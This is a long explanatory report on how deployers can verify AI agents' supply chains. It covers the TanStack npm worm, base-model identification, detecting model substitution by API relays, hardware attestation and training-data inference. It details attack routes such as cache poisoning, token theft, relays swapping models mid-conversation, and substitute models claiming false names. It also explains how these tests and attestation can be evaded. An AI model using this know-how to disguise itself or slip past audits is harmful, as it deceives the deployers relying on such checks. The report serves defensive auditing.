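TanStack publishes free libraries for building web applications. One of them had about 12.7 million downloads a week in May 2026, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* by NewMaxx (2026). The project published its libraries through GitHub's build service, using short-lived tokens instead of stored passwords.

According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, an outside attacker submitted a proposed change to TanStack's code on the morning of 11 May. An automated job ran the attacker's code, without needing anyone at TanStack to approve it, to measure how the change would affect the size of the finished packages. That job shared a cache with the job that builds releases, and the attacker's code planted altered files in it. The attacker then replaced the proposal with an empty change and closed it, which left little for a maintainer to notice.

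The altered files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours. At 19:15 UTC a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from another contributor. This started the release job, which loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code on the release machine. That code took the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The tests had failed, so the job never reached its own publishing step. A second accepted change set off the same sequence a minute later. Between 19:20 and 19:26, npm received 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each.

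All of the malicious releases had valid attestations. According to the SLSA project's analysis, the attestations correctly named GitHub's build service, TanStack's repository and its release script. The attacker had not stolen an npm password or edited the release script. A consumer who ran every check in step 6 would have accepted the malware.

The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of GitHub's official advisory, lists what the malware stole, including cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and the keys developers use to log in to servers. The malware then looked up which other packages the victim maintained and republished them with a copy of itself inside.

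The worm spread this way to more than 170 packages, by the SLSA project's count. NewMaxx's tally on 12 May included 65 packages from UiPath, which sells automation software and agents, and the JavaScript and Python client libraries of the AI laboratory Mistral AI. Developers use those libraries to call Mistral's models, so a malicious version could have ended up in an agent's scaffold. The attack also reached companies that only used TanStack's code. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion got into the company's GitHub environment but not customers' production systems.

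TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. An outside researcher reported the malware publicly at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. TanStack could not withdraw most of the packages, because npm does not let publishers remove a package that other packages depend on. The malicious versions remained available for hours longer, until npm's staff took them down.

The SLSA project disputes several reports that the packages had Level 3 provenance, SLSA's highest build level. It says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that the attack relied on two things Level 3 forbids: one job altered a cache that another job used, and code inside the build could reach the signing identity. A platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this route.

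The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument is sound. The specification explicitly forbids cache poisoning, and GitHub's documentation also rates GitHub's attestations as Level 2. A valid signature doesn't establish the level. To determine it, the consumer has to know how the build service that made the attestation works, and few consumers can assess that.

The SLSA project also concedes that a build service can accurately record what it ran but cannot determine whether the producer intended to release that code. This limitation matters more for deployers, and it remains at Level 3. On 1 June, three weeks after the TanStack attack, someone took over a GitHub account and used it to publish credential-stealing malware in 32 Red Hat packages. getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat* reports that the attacker added malicious commits and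 started the existing build process, which produced packages with valid attestations. If so, the attacker did not need to tamper with the build, because the source code was already malicious.

### What would have helped

Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a source track, which covers how a commit was made. Its attestations can record who made the commit, whether the required review took place and whether the repository's protections were on at the time. A customer that required evidence of review would have had a good chance of rejecting the Red Hat packages. That requirement would probably not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the release jobs started from genuine commits that a maintainer had accepted, and the malicious code came in through the cache.

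A much simpler measure would have caught the TanStack attack. Both release jobs failed, and a failed job should not publish anything. The SLSA project estimates that an alert for failed jobs that publish would have revealed the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the job succeeded. The alert would have worked only because the attacker's code broke the tests, which TanStack counts as luck, and a more careful attacker would have let the job finish normally.

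Independent rebuilding would have worked against the careful attacker too. A rebuilder is a separate organisation that builds the package from the same source code on its own machines. It would not have loaded TanStack's poisoned cache, so customers who used the rebuilder's copy would have received a clean one. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same inputs always give the same file, anyone can also compare the two copies to see that something is wrong with the original.

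Rebuilding is practical on a large scale. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one version of the Linux distribution Debian were reproducible. But a rebuilder needs the source code, and *Reproducibility is Not Enough* found that between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid link to a source repository. Suppliers of closed-source agents would have to show their code to outsiders, and many would refuse. Rebuilding also takes time, so it protects only customers who wait for the result before they install. It would not have exposed the Red Hat malware, because rebuilding from the same malicious commits would have produced the same malicious packages.

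The alert is the easiest of these measures to apply to model training. A supplier that keeps a register of its training jobs could flag any new weights that do not match a completed and approved job. The supplier has to set this up itself, but doing so requires no new research.

Source attestations have a looser counterpart for models. A model's "source" is its training data, its base model and its training settings. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) showed with a proof of concept that a training platform can hash and sign a record of all of these. Reviewing the source is harder than signing it, because nobody can read billions of training documents the way a colleague can read a 30-line code change and object to it.

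Rebuilding a trained model exactly is rarely practical. Training a large model involves vast numbers of additions spread over many chips, which round each result. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding slightly, and each difference affects the steps that follow. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different weights, and so different hashes, even if nobody tampered with either run. The verifier would also have to pay for the whole run again. Repeating the invoice agent's fine-tuning would cost far less, but an exact match would still depend on reproducing the supplier's hardware and software settings.

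Quantization is a more promising candidate because it is a short calculation on existing weights. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common format. After they worked out two settings that the publishers had left out, seven of the eight matched exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. Publishers could make this check possible by recording a few more settings. A match would show that the publisher had quantized the original weights honestly, but if those weights contained a backdoor, the rebuilt copy would contain it too.

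## Can a deployer tell which base model an agent runs on?

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, launched Composer 2 and presented the model as its own. Cursor did not say in the announcement that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Cursor had around 50,000 business customers at the time, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026).

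The base model's name became public within hours. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn sent the editor's network traffic through a local proxy, a program that records messages on their way to a server, and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl" in one of the requests. The Decoder instead credits Moonshot employees who had examined the model. One of them reportedly found that its tokenizer matched Kimi's.

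Outsiders can often check which tokenizer a model uses because model services usually report how many tokens (units of text) each request contained. If two models give the same counts for a long list of odd strings, they almost certainly share a tokenizer. This doesn't prove that one model was built from the other, since a laboratory can train a model from scratch with somebody else's tokenizer.

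Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised partnership with the hosting firm Fireworks AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, and Cursor named the same base when it released Composer 2.5.

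Cursor's customers learned all this because of an oversight. The previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. If Cursor had blocked it from the start, or had renamed the model, customers would have learned nothing from the traffic. Fynn also needed the software to run on the user's own computer to intercept its traffic. The invoice agent calls its model from the supplier's servers, so the wholesaler can't do the same.

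A deployer may want to know the base model because some rules restrict models by origin, or because models can inherit weaknesses from their base. It may also want to check that it is getting the exact model it pays for, which requires a different kind of test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, point out that a fingerprint (a pattern in a model's answers used to recognise it or its descendants) should survive fine-tuning. A test for the exact model should instead detect any change, including quantization. Composer 2, for example, should pass a test for descent from Kimi K2.5 but fail a test for being that exact model.

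### Is this model descended from that one?

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies to models roughly the reasoning a teacher might use to detect copying in an exam. Two students who both answer a question correctly may just know the subject, but if they share a string of unusual wrong answers, one has probably copied.

Their method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. The tester puts each question to the source model (the suspected ancestor) four times, rotating the options so that every answer appears once under each letter. A question is useful if it meets these conditions:

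- The source model keeps choosing the same answer when its letter changes.
- It prefers that answer by a wide margin, so a little further training is unlikely to change its choice.
- The answer is wrong, and an unrelated model rarely chooses it.

The tester keeps the 40 best questions and puts them to the suspect model, again in four rotations each. This gives 160 answers, and the alignment score is the share of them that match the source model's recorded choices:

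A = matching answers / (40 × 4)

An unreadable reply counts as a mismatch. A score near 1 suggests descent.

The paper uses Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to show the effect of choosing questions carefully. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of the model gave the same answer as the original 32 times, and Qwen3-1.7B, which the paper treats as unrelated, did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the fine-tuned version matched the original 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B matched it 10 times, the average expected from guessing among four options.

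The full test covered 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.967, meaning a randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 96.7% of the time. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the method detected 87.8% of the related ones. It also remained accurate when the suspect models ran with added instructions, retrieved documents or different sampling settings.

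These results assume that the supplier doesn't adapt to the test. The supplier may know how the method works, but it doesn't know which questions the tester will ask and doesn't filter or alter its answers. A supplier that wanted to hide its base model could train the model to answer MMLU questions differently. The paper suggests private question sets as a partial defence, but doesn't test them against a supplier that is trying to evade detection.

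The method also needs the source model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. Anyone with enough hardware can compute these for an open-weight base, but the experiments used models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has a trillion. Cursor had also trained its model much more than a light fine-tune involves. Stemma might well have recognised Composer 2, but these results don't show that it would have.

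Other lineage tests have done well in their inventors' experiments but badly in other people's. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which searches for prompts on which the base model narrowly prefers one particular word over another, then checks whether the suspect model has the same preference. The paper reported high detection with almost no false alarms on about 700 variants of five base models. In Stemma's benchmark, LLMPrint had an AUC of 0.516, barely better than chance.

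The prompt format partly explains this. Half of the source models in that benchmark were raw pretrained models, which the testers queried in plain text, but they queried many of the suspect models in a chat format. The older methods performed poorly under this mismatch. When every model received plain text, one older method reached an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.965 for Stemma, although Stemma still detected more related pairs at the 1% false-alarm rate. Deployers have reason to be wary of accuracy figures from benchmarks whose test conditions differ from those of their own agents.

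A 1% false-alarm rate is also less reassuring if the deployer has no particular base model in mind. Testing one agent against 50 unrelated models at that rate gives about a 40% chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a test for a whole list of candidates. The test measures how far each candidate's answers are from the agent's and checks whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, it moves that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the check on the rest.

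When two of the 50 candidate models were real ancestors, the list included both in 96% of trials and had 2.1 names on average. The models tested were small, with at most 3 billion parameters. The statistical guarantee covers only ancestors among the candidates, so if a supplier started from a model outside that set, the list would not include that model.

### Is this the exact model I pay for?

A company that sells access to a named model can save money by serving a smaller or quantized one. The usual way to check is Model Equality Testing, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, describe and use as a baseline. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two piles of replies character by character. The gap between the piles is:

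gap = (average similarity within pile 1) + (average similarity within pile 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the piles)

If both piles of replies come from the same model, replies from different piles resemble each other about as much as replies from the same pile, so the gap between the two similarities is close to zero. To find out how large a gap chance alone can produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the replies into two random piles and recalculates the gap. A real gap larger than 95% of the shuffled ones counts as evidence of a different model. In a trial on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, the method flagged 11.

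The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues needs only one reply from the service per prompt. The tester generates many replies to the same prompt with a local copy of the claimed model, then ranks the service's reply among them by how predictable its words are to that copy. If the service runs the claimed model, its ranks across many prompts are spread evenly from lowest to highest, which a standard statistical test can check. The prompts can look like ordinary user requests, so a dishonest service has trouble recognising the test and switching to the genuine model for it. The tester needs to run the claimed model locally, which rules out closed models such as Claude or GPT.

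Both methods compare replies with a reference that the tester collects separately, and *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) shows that this fails in long conversations. In the paper, a relay, which is a reseller that forwards customers' requests to a model and passes back the answers, uses the genuine model for the first four turns of a conversation and then switches to a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation at every turn, so in Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn still saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

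Switching models partway through a conversation is also hard to detect. A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing detected DeepSeek presented as Claude Sonnet in 97% of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in only 72% when it took over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. A model that continues a conversation imitates the style of the earlier turns. When Tian rewrote those turns in the style of a third model, the style of the replies moved towards that model instead.

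A long conversation also changes how a genuine model answers. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long conversation. A standard equality test that used fresh conversations as its reference therefore rejected each of the nine genuine models in the experiment in 55% to 100% of repetitions.

A deployer can't reliably identify an agent's base model by asking for its name. DeepSeek gave its name as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and one line of hidden instructions made every substitute model give the name of the model it had replaced.

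Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the reference the same history as the reply. At each turn that the tester wants to check, it sends the whole conversation so far to the claimed model's official service several times. It then scores these reference replies and the relay's reply by how much they read like the claimed model, and calculates:

u = (L + V × (T + 1)) / (m + 1)

m is the number of references, L is the number that score lower than the relay's reply, T is the number that tie with it, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. For an honest relay, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A small u means the relay's reply looks less like the claimed model than the claimed model's own replies do.

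Suppose there are four references and the relay's reply ranks last. Then L and T are both 0, so u is V/5, which lies between 0 and 0.2 and averages 0.1. To combine several turns, the tester adds up their values of −2 ln u. One turn with u = 0.1 scores 4.6, below the threshold of 5.99 that an honest relay would exceed 5% of the time. One last-place reply falls short of the threshold because an honest reply also ranks last of five one time in five. Four such turns score 18.4, above the four-turn threshold of 15.5. An honest relay would rank last in all four turns in only one of 625 conversations.

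In trials with two closed models, LINEUP detected 81% of the substitutions after four checked turns and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. It needed 16 calls to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. But the references have to be collected at about the same time as the relay's replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions.

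### What audits of resellers have found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell well-known models without disclosing where they send the requests. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested three of them. Of the 24 combinations of service and model checked, 11 failed a fingerprint test. On one set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the three resellers.

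A later audit of newer models, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, using factual questions that the genuine models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. The relays' answers were compared with official answers from the same period. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap this large between the price groups would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that cheap relays are worse is suggestive at best.

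The auditors also found problems that a test of model identity would miss. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. The difference could come from hidden instructions that the relay adds to each request or from false accounting. Wu and colleagues stress that their comparison can't identify the model behind a relay, because changed settings or instructions also affect answers.

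These relay services matter to a deployer because its supplier may be buying model access from one. A supplier that uses a cheap relay can give the deployer the wrong model name without knowing it.

### Why a finished agent is harder to test

Nearly all of these tests require the tester to write the whole prompt and read the raw answer. The wholesaler can do neither with the invoice agent. The wholesaler submits an invoice and gets back a booking, and the agent isn't designed to answer test questions.

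A supplier's system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a user's message, can also cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues added a system prompt to five open-weight models without changing the weights, so any alarm was false. The last row of the table, AgentProv, is their own test.

| Test | Blank prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
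| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Rank-based test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The blank prompt was a single space, whereas a real agent's instructions can be thousands of words long. Those instructions are usually secret, so the wholesaler can't reproduce them for a fair comparison. The same secrecy rules out LINEUP, which needs the full history given to the model.

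An equality test compares the service with a trusted copy of the same model. Only the supplier has a copy of the fine-tuned invoice model, so the wholesaler cannot run this test. The wholesaler could at most test whether the model was derived from a public base model.

Many agents also use several models, for example a cheap one to sort mail and an expensive one to decide about payments. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes services that replace a model for every request from those that replace it for only some. Partial replacement is harder to detect. In Tian's simulations, a relay that used the substitute for a quarter of later turns escaped detection about two times in three, even after eight checked turns. An agent's mixture of models may be legitimate, so the deployer would first need a list of the models the supplier is allowed to use.

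Some newer tests use the agent's actions as evidence of its base model. AgentProv gives the model a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars. Models consistently choose some equivalent tools more often than others, apparently because of their training. The tester runs 20 such situations 50 times each, records how often the model chooses each tool, and compares the frequencies with those of a trusted copy, using the same kind of shuffling as before. This takes 1,000 queries and costs less than a dollar at typical prices.

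The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment. It still detected substitutes that were told to imitate the genuine model's preferences. But a service that used GPT-5.4 for 40% of requests and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini for the rest passed as GPT-5.4. The tester also has to supply the list of tools. A supplier can do this when testing the model service it buys from, but a customer of the finished agent usually can't.

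Coding agents are easier to test because their scaffold often runs on the customer's machine. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIDAR, a method that gives an agent six small programming tasks in three pairs. In one pair, the agent has to convert names to lower case. In the second version of that task, one of the tests supplied with the code is wrong and passes only if the capitals are kept. LIDAR records whether the agent follows the specification or departs from it, which files it reads, and how it checks its work.

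When the true model was one of 24 candidates, LIDAR identified it in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the scaffold. When the experiment also included models outside the reference collection, LIDAR correctly identified 71% to 76% of the known models and misclassified 12% to 15% of the unknown ones as known.

It also needs recordings of each known model working in the same scaffold. A customer can make these for an open-source scaffold that accepts any model. For an agent with one fixed model, such as the invoice agent, only the supplier could make them.

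### When the model changes after approval

A correct identification shows only which model the agent was running on when it was tested. The agent's supplier, or the firm it buys the model from, can replace the hosted model at any time. Many model services offer dated versions, which should stay the same, and general names that point to the newest version. If an agent uses a general name, its model can change without any action by the agent's supplier.

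Wu and colleagues repeated their audit of relays after 11 to 18 days. Seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model that they tested twice gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes may be statistical noise rather than a change of model. Either way, a single clean result was weak evidence about the following two weeks.

A deployer can detect a change in an agent without knowing which model the agent started with. The wholesaler could set aside 200 old invoices and run them through the agent twice on the day it approves the product, in a test mode that doesn't book anything. If the two runs differ on four invoices, that is the agent's normal variation. If a run the next month differs from the first on 30 invoices, something has changed, though it could be the instructions or a tool rather than the model. Ambiguous invoices are the most useful because a small change in the model is more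 likely to change the agent's decision on them.

The method takes little effort and requires only the test mode from the supplier. It can't detect a change that affects only inputs outside the sample, and a supplier that recognised the 200 invoices could keep running the old model on them.

### Remote attestation

Behavioural tests infer the model from its answers. Remote attestation uses the server's hardware to report what it has loaded. If the invoice agent's supplier offered it, it would work roughly like this:

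1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. The supplier starts the model server in a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and that software hashes the weights before it uses them.
3. The wholesaler's software sends the server a fresh random number, so that the supplier can't answer with an old report.
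4. The processor signs a report that contains the random number, the hashes and a new public key, whose private half stays inside the protected area.
5. The wholesaler's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones the wholesaler approved.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the invoice with the public key from the report. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it.

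Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which need to produce their own report and communicate with the main processor over an encrypted link. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips can do both.

Attestation is well suited to detecting a change to the model after approval, because the hash of the weights would no longer match. It is less useful for identifying the base model, because the hash of the supplier's fine-tuned weights doesn't resemble the base model's hash. The wholesaler can confirm that the supplier is still using the same model as last month, but not where that model came from. To learn that, it would need a signed record of the fine-tuning job, like the one the AIBoMGen prototype produces.

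The protection also covers only what runs inside the protected area. If the supplier's scaffold runs outside it, the scaffold can alter an invoice on the way in or a booking on the way out, or send some of the work to a different model. Wu and colleagues describe proposals to close this gap. One runs a relay's forwarding software in its own protected area, and another has the model's provider sign each response. The proposals require every firm in the chain to cooperate.

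A correct report can still describe software with a flaw, like the one that let the intruder into NEAR AI.

The hardware also has weaknesses. Programs on the same machine can sometimes infer secrets from side effects such as timing or memory use, and faults in the processor's internal software can undermine the protection until the chip maker fixes them. Physical access is a more serious problem. In 2025, academic researchers placed inexpensive devices between processors and their memory chips and recovered keys used to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that the machine never loaded.

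Chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. This matters a great deal if the supplier owns the server, because the supplier is the party the wholesaler wants to check. Attestation is more convincing when the machine belongs to a large cloud company whose staff have no reason to help the supplier cheat, and when the attestation report shows that the machine is in that company's data centre, which standard reports often don't show.

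### Proofs of inference

Cryptography can in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. In a proof of inference, the supplier publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it provides a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given input. The wholesaler can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights, and the supplier could not forge one without breaking the underlying cryptography.

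Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, because the supplier has to translate every step of the model's calculation into a form the proof system can handle. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which normally takes well under a second to run. If the invoice agent called such a model five times per invoice, with one proof for each call, 200 invoices would need about 250 hours of proving. Newer systems are faster, but proving inference still takes far more computation than inference itself, and the most capable open-weight models have many times more than 13 billion parameters.

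Methods that need less computation provide less certainty. Wu and colleagues mention several, including one that checks the model's intermediate values and one that verifies only sampled blocks of the computation. A third, Token-DiFR, compares the service's output token by token with that of a trusted copy using the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices as it writes.

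Spot checks could reveal whether a supplier has swapped the model behind a fine-tuned agent. The supplier would give an independent auditor a copy of the approved weights and log every request, answer and seed. The auditor would then rerun 100 requests chosen at random, which would take about as much compute as answering them the first time. If the supplier had used another model for 5% of requests, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would have to choose the requests after the supplier had sent the answers, and the deployer would have to check that the logged answers match the ones it received. Otherwise the supplier could run the chosen requests on the approved model and log those answers instead.

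## Can a deployer check what data the model was trained on?

A model's weights contain no list of the texts it was trained on. Each training example slightly changes a huge number of weights, and later examples change the same weights again, so nobody can isolate one text's effect in the finished model. The model's behaviour is also a poor guide to its training data, because two suppliers could fine-tune the same base model on different companies' invoices and end up with agents that book bills almost identically.

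From outside, a deployer can verify less about training data than about the base model, the tools or a backdoor. The deployer can try to identify the base model by working through a list of known candidates. A backdoor is harder to rule out, but it changes the agent's actions when the trigger appears. There is no list of candidate datasets, and a dataset may never affect the agent in a way the deployer would notice.

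### Guessing from the model's answers

Membership inference means guessing from a model's answers whether a particular text was in its training data. It works, when it works, because training on a text makes the model assign higher probabilities to that text's tokens. The tester runs the text through the model and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. A high average may only mean that the text is predictable, so stronger tests subtract the result from a reference model, a similar model that never saw the text:

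score = average log-probability under the tested model − average log-probability under the reference model

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how well this works under nearly ideal conditions. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and its order. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and repeated the final 50 billion tokens of the model's general training with the chosen documents inserted. They compared the result with the institute's original run, which was identical apart from the insertions and so a closer reference than any real tester would have.

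A single exposure made a new document's tokens about 2% more probable, on average, than those of its partner. This difference is easy to detect across thousands of documents but rarely large enough to identify one. The test caught 3.8% of the used documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused ones. A version that adjusted for the noise in each document's score caught 8.8%. Without a reference model, no method caught more than 1.6%. If only 0.2% of the suspected documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of those the basic test flagged would be false alarms.

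Some texts are easier to detect. With a threshold set specifically for posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the test caught 52% of them, apparently because they are short and formulaic. The test also does better on text the model has seen repeatedly. It caught 6% of research papers seen once and 79% of those seen eight times, although the second figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Invoices are short and formulaic, and fine-tuning usually goes over its data more than once, so the invoice agent's training data might be easier to detect than most. However, *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of only about 0.49 to 0.59 (0.5 is chance) for the older methods it uses for comparison on fine-tuned models.

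More computing power does not make membership inference reliable either. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters each. Under ordinary training conditions, the attacks' AUC never reached 0.7.

A deployer may still come across products or papers that report much better results. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as unused ones. A simple word-counting classifier with no access to the model caught 94.7% of the training texts, with 5% false alarms, because it had learned to tell old articles from new ones. For a fairer comparison, the paper took all its texts from one shuffled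 training set. Texts the model had seen by a certain point in its training counted as used, and later ones as unused. None of the six published methods tested this way, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, had an AUC significantly above chance.

### Testing a whole collection

A test for a whole collection of texts can succeed where a test for one text fails, because small effects add up across the collection. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The test needed 87 pairs when it used a weaker but more realistic reference, an earlier published version of the same model.

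The comparison texts have to match the suspect ones closely. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers that had never been inserted into the training data with unused Stack Exchange posts. The test classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, because the model had trained on many other research papers, which made all research papers more predictable to it. In the same way, a model trained on other companies' invoices would find the wholesaler's invoices more predictable, even if it had never trained on them.

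*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that suitable comparison texts rarely exist, because people who create data seldom set some aside for a later audit. The paper generates artificial texts instead, though these may differ from the real ones. Suppose the wholesaler's contract forbids the supplier to train on its invoices. Each month, the wholesaler could pick a few invoices at random, have a clerk book them by hand and never show them to the agent. If the supplier's model later predicted the text of the processed invoices better than that of the withheld ones, that would be good evidence of a breach.

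To run this test, the wholesaler would need the model's token probabilities, which the agent doesn't provide. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's text output. The tester fine-tunes the model a little and measures how much its answers change, but a customer of a finished agent can't fine-tune the model. Either test would require cooperation from the supplier or from an auditor with access to the weights.

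These tests also need a specific collection of data to check, so the wholesaler can use them to find out whether its own invoices were in the training data, but not what else was in it.

### What a hash of the training file settles

Suppose the supplier shows the wholesaler the SHA-256 hash of its fine-tuning file, which holds 10,000 old invoices with their correct bookings. If an auditor receives the file six months later and computes the same hash, the auditor knows the file has not changed since the supplier shared the hash.

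The hash doesn't show that the supplier trained on this file. The supplier could have hashed a clean file and trained on another, or trained on this one plus 200 invoices that it left out. The hash also doesn't show that the contents are harmless. A file containing 50 invoices with the wrong bank account marked as correct would still have a valid hash, and the wholesaler couldn't look for those invoices because it can't read the file's contents from the hash.

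The file covers only the fine-tuning data. The laboratory that made the base model trained it on trillions of tokens, and few laboratories publish their training data.

In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose signing the hash of each dataset and linking it to the training code and the resulting weights. This makes a named party answerable for the claim that a given dataset produced a given model. They list detecting poisoned data among the scheme's uses, but a hash can reveal only poison added after signing. The scheme also assumes, as they acknowledge, that dataset providers and signers are trustworthy, so a dishonest supplier could sign a false link between a dataset and a model.

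### Training on a platform that keeps the record

One way to stop a supplier from making up the record is to have somebody else write it. AIBoMGen, the prototype by Vandendriessche and colleagues, is a training service that acts as a neutral observer:

1. The supplier uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings. It can't upload its own training code or log in to the machine.
2. The platform starts an isolated container and runs one of a few approved training programs.
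3. When the training ends, the platform hashes the inputs, the finished model, the logs and the performance figures.
4. It puts the hashes in an in-toto attestation, writes a bill of materials that refers to it, and signs both with its own key.
5. Anyone with the public key can check the signatures, and anyone with one of the files can check it against its recorded hash.

The platform hashes the dataset it trains on, so the supplier can't provide a clean file for the record and a different one for training. The supplier also can't train a different model elsewhere and attach the record to it, because the hash of that model's weights wouldn't match the one in the record.

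The supplier could still upload a starting model that it had secretly trained on other data. The record would contain that model's hash but not its training history, so the wholesaler should compare the hash with the one the laboratory published for the base model. If the supplier runs the platform, it can also change the software that writes the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform.

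Writing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job on average, and it took no longer for jobs that trained for 231 seconds than for those that trained for 13. The supplier mainly loses flexibility. The prototype can only train TensorFlow models that classify things or predict numbers from tables and images, so it couldn't fine-tune the invoice agent's language model. A poisoned dataset in the correct format also passes the prototype's checks.

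AICert, another system that Vandendriessche and colleagues describe, comes closer to what the invoice agent needs. It fine-tunes models inside a fixed container and uses a security chip to tie the dataset's hash to the finished weights. The verifier then relies more on the hardware than before and less on the platform's operator.

### Replaying saved checkpoints

A supplier that trains on its own machines can keep evidence for others to check later. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the exact batch of data used at each step. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights on the recorded data, and checks whether this produces the next saved weights. If the supplier recorded clean invoices but trained on different ones, the repeated training should produce different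 weights.

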